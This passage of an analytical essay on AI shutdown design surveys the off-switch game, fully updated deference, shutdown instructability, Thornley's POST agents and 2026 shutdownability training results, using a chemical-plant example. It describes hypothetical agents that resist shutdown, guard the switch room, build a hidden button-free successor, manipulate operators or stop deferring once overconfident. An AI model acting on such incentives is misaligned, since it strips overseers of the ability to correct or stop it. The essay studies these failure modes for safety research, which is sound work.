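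A separate planning world doesn't by itself improve the agent's bets. If the designers cut the link between hazard and press in that world, the agent quotes the same prices as any other severed agent and loses 7.92 pence a ticket. The owners could have a trading desk use the accurate model and let the planner only run the plant. They would have to keep the planner from trading, or a dealer could profit from the difference between its prices and the desk's, as he did with the agent and the human manager.

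Even then, the planner would choose what the plant needs. Suppose it asks for the containment equipment, and the desk pays a fair market price of 5 units a day for something worth 1. To refuse the purchase, the desk would have to know how often the plant will be running during a leak, and use the accurate model for that decision too. The owners can also move decisions about the vents and the gas alarm to the accurate model, but severing no longer protects the decisions they move. If they also moved the planner's choice to build an arm or provoke the operator, and the model valued that choice by conditioning on the button, the agent would be managing the news again.

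## Designs in which the press carries information

An agent that understands that operators press the button because of leaks has a reason to stop when they press it, because carrying on is probably a bad idea. Severing removes that reason, so severed designs need a shutdown utility that rewards stopping for its own sake. Other designs let the agent keep treating a press as evidence. They avoid most of the bad bets at the plant, but each gives up part of what Soares and colleagues wanted from a shutdown button.

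### Waiting for the operator

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot with a plan whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. The robot tries to do whatever is best for that person, and has no separate shutdown utility. It can bypass the person and act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can announce the plan and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If π(U) is the chance that the person allows a plan worth U, the three options have these values:

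- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[U × π(U)]

Suppose the person allows every good plan and stops every bad one. Waiting then keeps all the gains from good plans and removes all the losses from bad ones. It beats acting at once by the average loss it prevents, and it beats switching off by the average gain it keeps. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the two:

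min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the theorem in decision theory that the expected value of free information is never negative.

Suppose the robot at the plant is planning a day's production, worth 10 units if the day is calm and −40 if there is a leak. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5. If the robot waits, production goes ahead on calm days without a press and on days when the operator misses a leak, so waiting is worth 0.882 × 10 − 0.010 × 40, or 8.42. The operator saves 3.6 units a day by stopping production during leaks and loses 0.18 through false alarms. If the operator made no mistakes, waiting would be worth 9.

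With the severed model's probabilities, waiting is worth 0.8028 × 10 − 0.0892 × 40 = 4.46 units. The robot therefore acts at once and gets 3.42 fewer units a day than it would by waiting. In that model the operator stops good and bad plans equally often, so the operator can only reduce the value of a plan that is good on average. The severed model undervalues waiting by 3.96 units, which is the covariance of hazard and press, 0.0792, multiplied by the 50-unit difference between a calm day and a leak.

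Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a robot that treats the person's choice as a chance event unrelated to U. For that robot, waiting amounts to a random choice between acting and switching off, so its expected value can't exceed that of the better option.

The two models also lead to different choices after a press. The accurate robot puts the chance of a leak at 83.3% and values carrying on at about −32, so it stops even without a reward for stopping. The severed robot still values carrying on at 5.

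A robot that uses the true joint distribution prices all the tickets in the earlier examples correctly. It also values the gas alarm that the severed agent would neglect. With this design, each extra leak the operator catches saves 40 units, so the alarm is worth 1.6 units a day. The robot gains nothing by building an arm that presses the button after bad news, because the same utility function applies with or without a press.

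However, the robot prefers the button to be pressed on days with a leak and not on calm days, and it will give something up to bring that about. This means it violates the indifference condition in Audere's proof, though it still satisfies the other condition, on sane betting.

### Fully updated deference

The robot waits only if it expects the person to decide better than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler would use an off-switch badly, so the car shouldn't offer one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise argues that a robot has less reason to let itself be switched off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

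At the plant, the robot's action depends on its own estimate of the chance of a leak. The figures below all use the same operator.

| Robot's estimate of a leak | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.79 | Acts at once |
| 10% | 5.00 | 8.42 | Waits |
| 50% | −15.00 | 2.90 | Waits |
| 90% | −35.00 | −2.62 | Switches itself off |

The agent waits when its estimate is between about 0.6% and 71%. Below that range, it expects the operator's false alarms to lose more than his correct presses save.

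If the robot has a good gas sensor, this does no harm, since acting at once is the right decision on a safe day. But suppose the sensor has failed and always shows clean air, so that the robot puts the chance of a leak at 0.1% when it is really 10%. The robot acts at once every day and loses the owners 3.42 units a day. If the operator manages to press the button anyway, the robot raises its estimate only to 4.3%. It then values carrying on at 7.8 units and has no reason to obey. Over the following months it will see about five times as many presses as it expected. A robot that had allowed for a broken sensor would work out that the sensor had failed, but one that hadn't would conclude that the operator pressed the button too readily.

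An Arbital article named this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers to people because it expects to learn from them. Once it thinks it has learned all they can tell it, it has no reason to defer, even if its conclusions are wrong. It may be wrong about values as well as facts. If the designers left the harm from leaks out of every utility function that the robot considers possible, it will be certain that production is worth 10 units a day. It then calculates that waiting is worth 8.92, so it acts at once.

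Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give part of an answer in a footnote, where they observe that a robot that knows the person's utility function exactly might still lack some fact that the person has. The robot at the plant can know precisely how bad a leak would be and still need an operator who can smell gas. If the person never makes a mistake, even a very confident robot loses nothing by waiting.

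Both answers depend on the robot having the right model of the person, and the paper's own model of a fallible person can be wrong. It sets π(U), the probability that the person lets a plan worth U go ahead, equal to 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Under this formula, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Suppose designers chose β to match the plant's operator on calm days, when he stops 2% of plans worth 10 units. The formula would then predict that he lets a plan worth −40 go ahead about once in six million times, but in fact he misses one leak in ten because he doesn't always smell the gas. A robot using the formula would treat his not stopping a plan as near proof that the plan is safe.

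*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a related result. If the person's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off-switch alone, so the paper advises against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. It leaves open whether designers could give the robot initial beliefs that favour deferring. Those beliefs would have to keep favouring it whatever the robot learned later.

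A different reply is that obedience needn't rest on information alone. Thorstad compares an agent to a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than leave it, but would rather drop it when told to than disobey. An agent that cares about respecting requests could likewise prefer to keep working but prefer to stop once someone asks. Learning more about leaks wouldn't weaken that preference. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train agents to be reliably averse to tampering with their buttons. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly trained agent needn't care so little about people that it would cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning.

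### Conditions on the agent and the operator

A robot in the off-switch game obeys only if it draws the right conclusion from a press. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control*, instead define control by how the agent and the person behave, whatever the agent's reasons. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If someone requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down with certainty.
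- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what that person can observe, carrying on has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- **Caution.** Stopping the agent has an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is whatever level the person considers neutral.

Requiring caution prevents an agent from avoiding being stopped by making itself indispensable. If the agent routed a town's water supply through its own pumps, for instance, a vigilant person would never ask it to stop, because stopping would be worse than continuing.

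Obedience is formally defined using the intervention do(B), so the agent must stop even if the request doesn't arise from its usual causes, including when nobody would normally make it. Vigilance is defined by conditioning on what the person has observed, which preserves the link between requests and hazards. The definition therefore uses an intervention to test how the agent responds to a request, without making the agent assume that requests have no causes.

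Carey and Everitt prove that the expected utility is never negative if all three conditions hold. Whenever the person's information favours stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. In every other case, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always stopped, which is zero or more under the caution condition.

This guarantee is modest, because it judges vigilance by the information the person has. Suppose the operator at the plant can't smell anything and the agent has let the gas alarm fail. As far as he can tell, production is worth 5 units a day, so he counts as vigilant even if he never presses the button. The agent can meet all three conditions while the owners get 5 units a day instead of 8.42. But the agent couldn't keep a plan that was harmful on average going this way, because a vigilant operator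 would have to stop it even if he knew nothing more.

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property, shutdown alignment, which requires the agent to stop whenever it should but doesn't require it to follow instructions. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user says. It stops whenever it should, but if the user came to value being obeyed, the user's utility would be −1, whereas shutting down would have given zero. The off-switch robot aims at this weaker property. The two properties coincide, roughly, when a cautious agent can't tell for itself whether it should stop, because it must then let the person give an accurate instruction and follow it.

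By this standard, neither compensation nor severing is enough. Carey and Everitt can prove that these designs produce an instructable agent only by assuming that an agent with no stake in the instruction will leave the person vigilant. The designs don't ensure this, as the pair's example of the manipulated operator showed.

Carey and Everitt therefore propose that the agent maximise an ordinary reward subject to the three conditions. At the plant, such an agent could use the true joint distribution and price its tickets correctly. Because the vigilance condition covers only needed presses, the agent could talk the operator out of a false alarm, but not out of pressing the button during a leak he had noticed.

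The drawback is that vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Designers who could write that function down would hardly need a shutdown button, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge. They suggest substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, tools that detect lying, and rules that favour small or reversible effects. Vigilance must also hold with probability one, so an operator who smelled gas and hesitated once in ten years would violate it.

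### No preference about how long to run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a design that doesn't require the agent to know what people value. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a complete history of the agent up to its shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one two-day history to another, but it has no preference between a two-day history and a five-day one, however good or bad either is. It chooses between them at random.

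Together with some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to move probability from one length to another. Under a stronger version, neutrality+, an agent that is uncertain about the length chooses between actions by adding up each action's expected utility given each possible length, ignoring how likely the action makes each length. Designers can set the relative scale of the utilities for different lengths during training, which has the same effect as choosing fixed weights for the lengths.

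Take the simplest case at the plant, where a press ends the agent's history today and otherwise it runs on. If w is the weight on a press, the agent values an action a at

(1 − w) × E[U | a, no B] + w × E[U | a, B]

This is Arbital's fixed-weight formula with the same utility function in both places. The expectations condition on the press instead of intervening on it, so the agent still infers from a press that there is probably a leak. It acts as though it couldn't change when it is shut down, but it still treats the shutdown as having causes. It also doesn't need the false beliefs that Thornley criticised in the two-subagent design, since it can know its chances of shutdown and ignore them.

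Like the earlier agent with fixed weights, this agent prices all the plant's tickets correctly if w matches the true chance of a press. With equal weights, it would pay up to 50 pence for the ticket on a press, though that ticket is worth 10.8 pence.

The worst losses come when the agent's own action changes the chance of a press. In Thornley's example, an agent that earns money for its user can work or steal. Working earns $1 now and carries a 1% chance of early shutdown. Stealing earns $2 now and carries a 99% chance. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 whether it worked or stole. Stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals. The user's expected earnings are then $3, compared with $100 if the agent had worked. A competitor could exploit the same weakness by paying the agent a dollar to do something outrageous.

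Thornley accepts this downside and answers that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown can be shut down and retrained. If the designers teach it to count theft as a loss, it will work. This is a fair answer for mistakes that people can tolerate once. But each round of retraining covers only the acts the designers have thought of or observed, and the competitor can look for another. Audere's proof also implies that some such bets will remain, since neutrality extends the condition on indifference to many lengths.

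#### Trades between unranked options

Leaving options unranked exposes an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with something worse than it started with. Suppose the agent expects to run for one day and earn £10. It has no preference between this and running for two days and earning £15 in total, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the two-day option and running for one day and earning £9, so it may swap again. It would then earn £1 less than it first expected for the same one-day run.

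Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for instance by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past choices affect present preferences. Thornley replies that designers need only know whether an agent can behave this way.

He also expects these trades to be rare once the agent is in use. A competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because it would then bet everything against that length for no gain. So all its options are gambles over the same set of lengths, and neutrality+ ranks all such gambles. This removes the pump but doesn't correct the prices, because w still determines what the agent pays for a ticket on a press.

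#### Managing the news again

A neutral agent conditions on its shutdown, so it can gain by rearranging which outcomes go with which length. Suppose the agent collects the winnings from the earlier coin whether or not anyone presses the button. With w at 0.108, the arm that presses the button after tails raises the agent's valuation from 5 to 0.892 × 10, or 8.92.

In Thornley's own example, by contrast, an agent has earned $2 and could earn $3 more after a lucky coin toss, but only if it avoids an early shutdown. Beforehand, it can build a robot that resists the shutdown if the toss is lucky. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, and leaves them at $2 given an early one. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free.

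Thornley doubts that this matters much in practice. The agent has to bind itself in advance, because after the toss it would no longer gain by resisting. Binding itself uses up resources, and with equal weights the robot isn't worth buying for more than about 42 cents. If the agent does go ahead, it will choose the way that uses the fewest resources, which he expects to be too obvious to go unnoticed. These reasons for doubt are weaker for the arm. With the plant's weights, the agent would give up as much as 3.92 units for it, and pressing its own button may take few resources.

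#### Supposing that nobody intervened

A neutral agent gives the case without a shutdown the same weight whatever it does. Suppose the operators would press the button 999 times in 1,000 if the agent removed the plant's safety valves. With w at 0.108, the agent still gives the case where they don't press it a weight of 0.892, almost nine hundred times its true probability. Its decision may then depend on what the world would be like if the operators had seen it remove the valves and let it continue.

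A critic of an earlier version of the proposal, which had much the same central rule, considered this a serious fault. It isn't clear what such a world would be like. The operators might be unconscious, or they might approve. Training would never produce an example, so the agent's behaviour would depend on unchecked guesses.

The critic offered a worst case in which a paperclip-making agent wants to build a successor that has no shutdown button, either openly or in secret. Building it openly would normally get the agent shut down, but the agent disregards that and considers only cases where it stays on. In those cases, people who knew about the successor would still fight it, so secrecy looks better. Thornley replied that if people watched an open attempt and left the agent running, this would suggest that they were willing to cooperate, so the agent might do better in the open. The critic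 answered that the most likely reason for people to hold back in that case was very unclear.

One way to settle the matter is to promise that nobody will shut the agent down on a few random days, whatever it does. If this applied to 1% of days, about nine in ten of the times the agent removed the valves and stayed on would fall on those days, so its survival would be almost no evidence about the operators. On ordinary days, the chance of a leak without a press would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%. The promise would thus break the link between presses and their causes mainly where the agent behaves worst. The critic mentioned such a scheme but didn't recommend it, partly because people who could keep the promise, and make an agent care about it, would have simpler ways to make the agent safe.

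#### Other ways of stopping the agent

Neutrality covers only shutdown, which Thornley suggests defining as receiving a particular signal. The agent can therefore still protect itself from other harms. For example, a litter-collecting robot should wait for a gap in the traffic, because being hit by a car doesn't involve receiving the signal. But losing power when someone turns off the plant's main switch doesn't either, so a POST agent may have a reason to guard the switch room, as the severed agent did.

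Another reader raised a more violent form of this worry, in which an agent secretly prepares to overcome people who stand in its way. Thornley answered that secrecy would help only if people would fight the agent's project without shutting the agent down, which he considers unlikely. The plant's operators should therefore always try the button first. They should also have several independent ways of sending the signal, which Thornley recommends in case the agent accidentally blocks one.

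#### Training and tests

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward for training agents to satisfy POST. The agent plays the same small game many times and gets less reward whenever it repeats a trajectory length it has chosen before. Since it can't observe or remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing the length at random.

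One reader objected that an agent could satisfy this reward without becoming indifferent. It could pick a length at random at the start and do everything possible to complete a run of that length. The agent would then have a reason to get rid of anyone who stood beside the controls and sometimes pressed them on a whim.

Later tests are relevant here because they include choices in which a model can give something up to influence its own shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents and fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the language models on choices of this kind, which were different from the choices in training.

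| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

After training, the two models almost never gave their highest probability to paying to influence shutdown. But a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still pay 20% to 30% of the time. Cullen and colleagues call the results early evidence.

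Depending on the algorithm, the game-playing agents scored 11% or 18% higher than conventionally trained agents on a measure called Usefulness. Thorstad points out that this measure compares an agent only with the best possible result for a run of the same length. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a longer one offers a hundred. An agent that chooses between the games at random and collects every coin gets a perfect score but averages 50.5 coins, while an agent that always chooses the longer game gets 100. Thorstad counts the difference as a tax on performance. Designers who want an agent that won't give up coins to keep itself running have to accept some of this tax, because an agent that reliably extended its run to collect more coins would also have a reason to resist being switched off.
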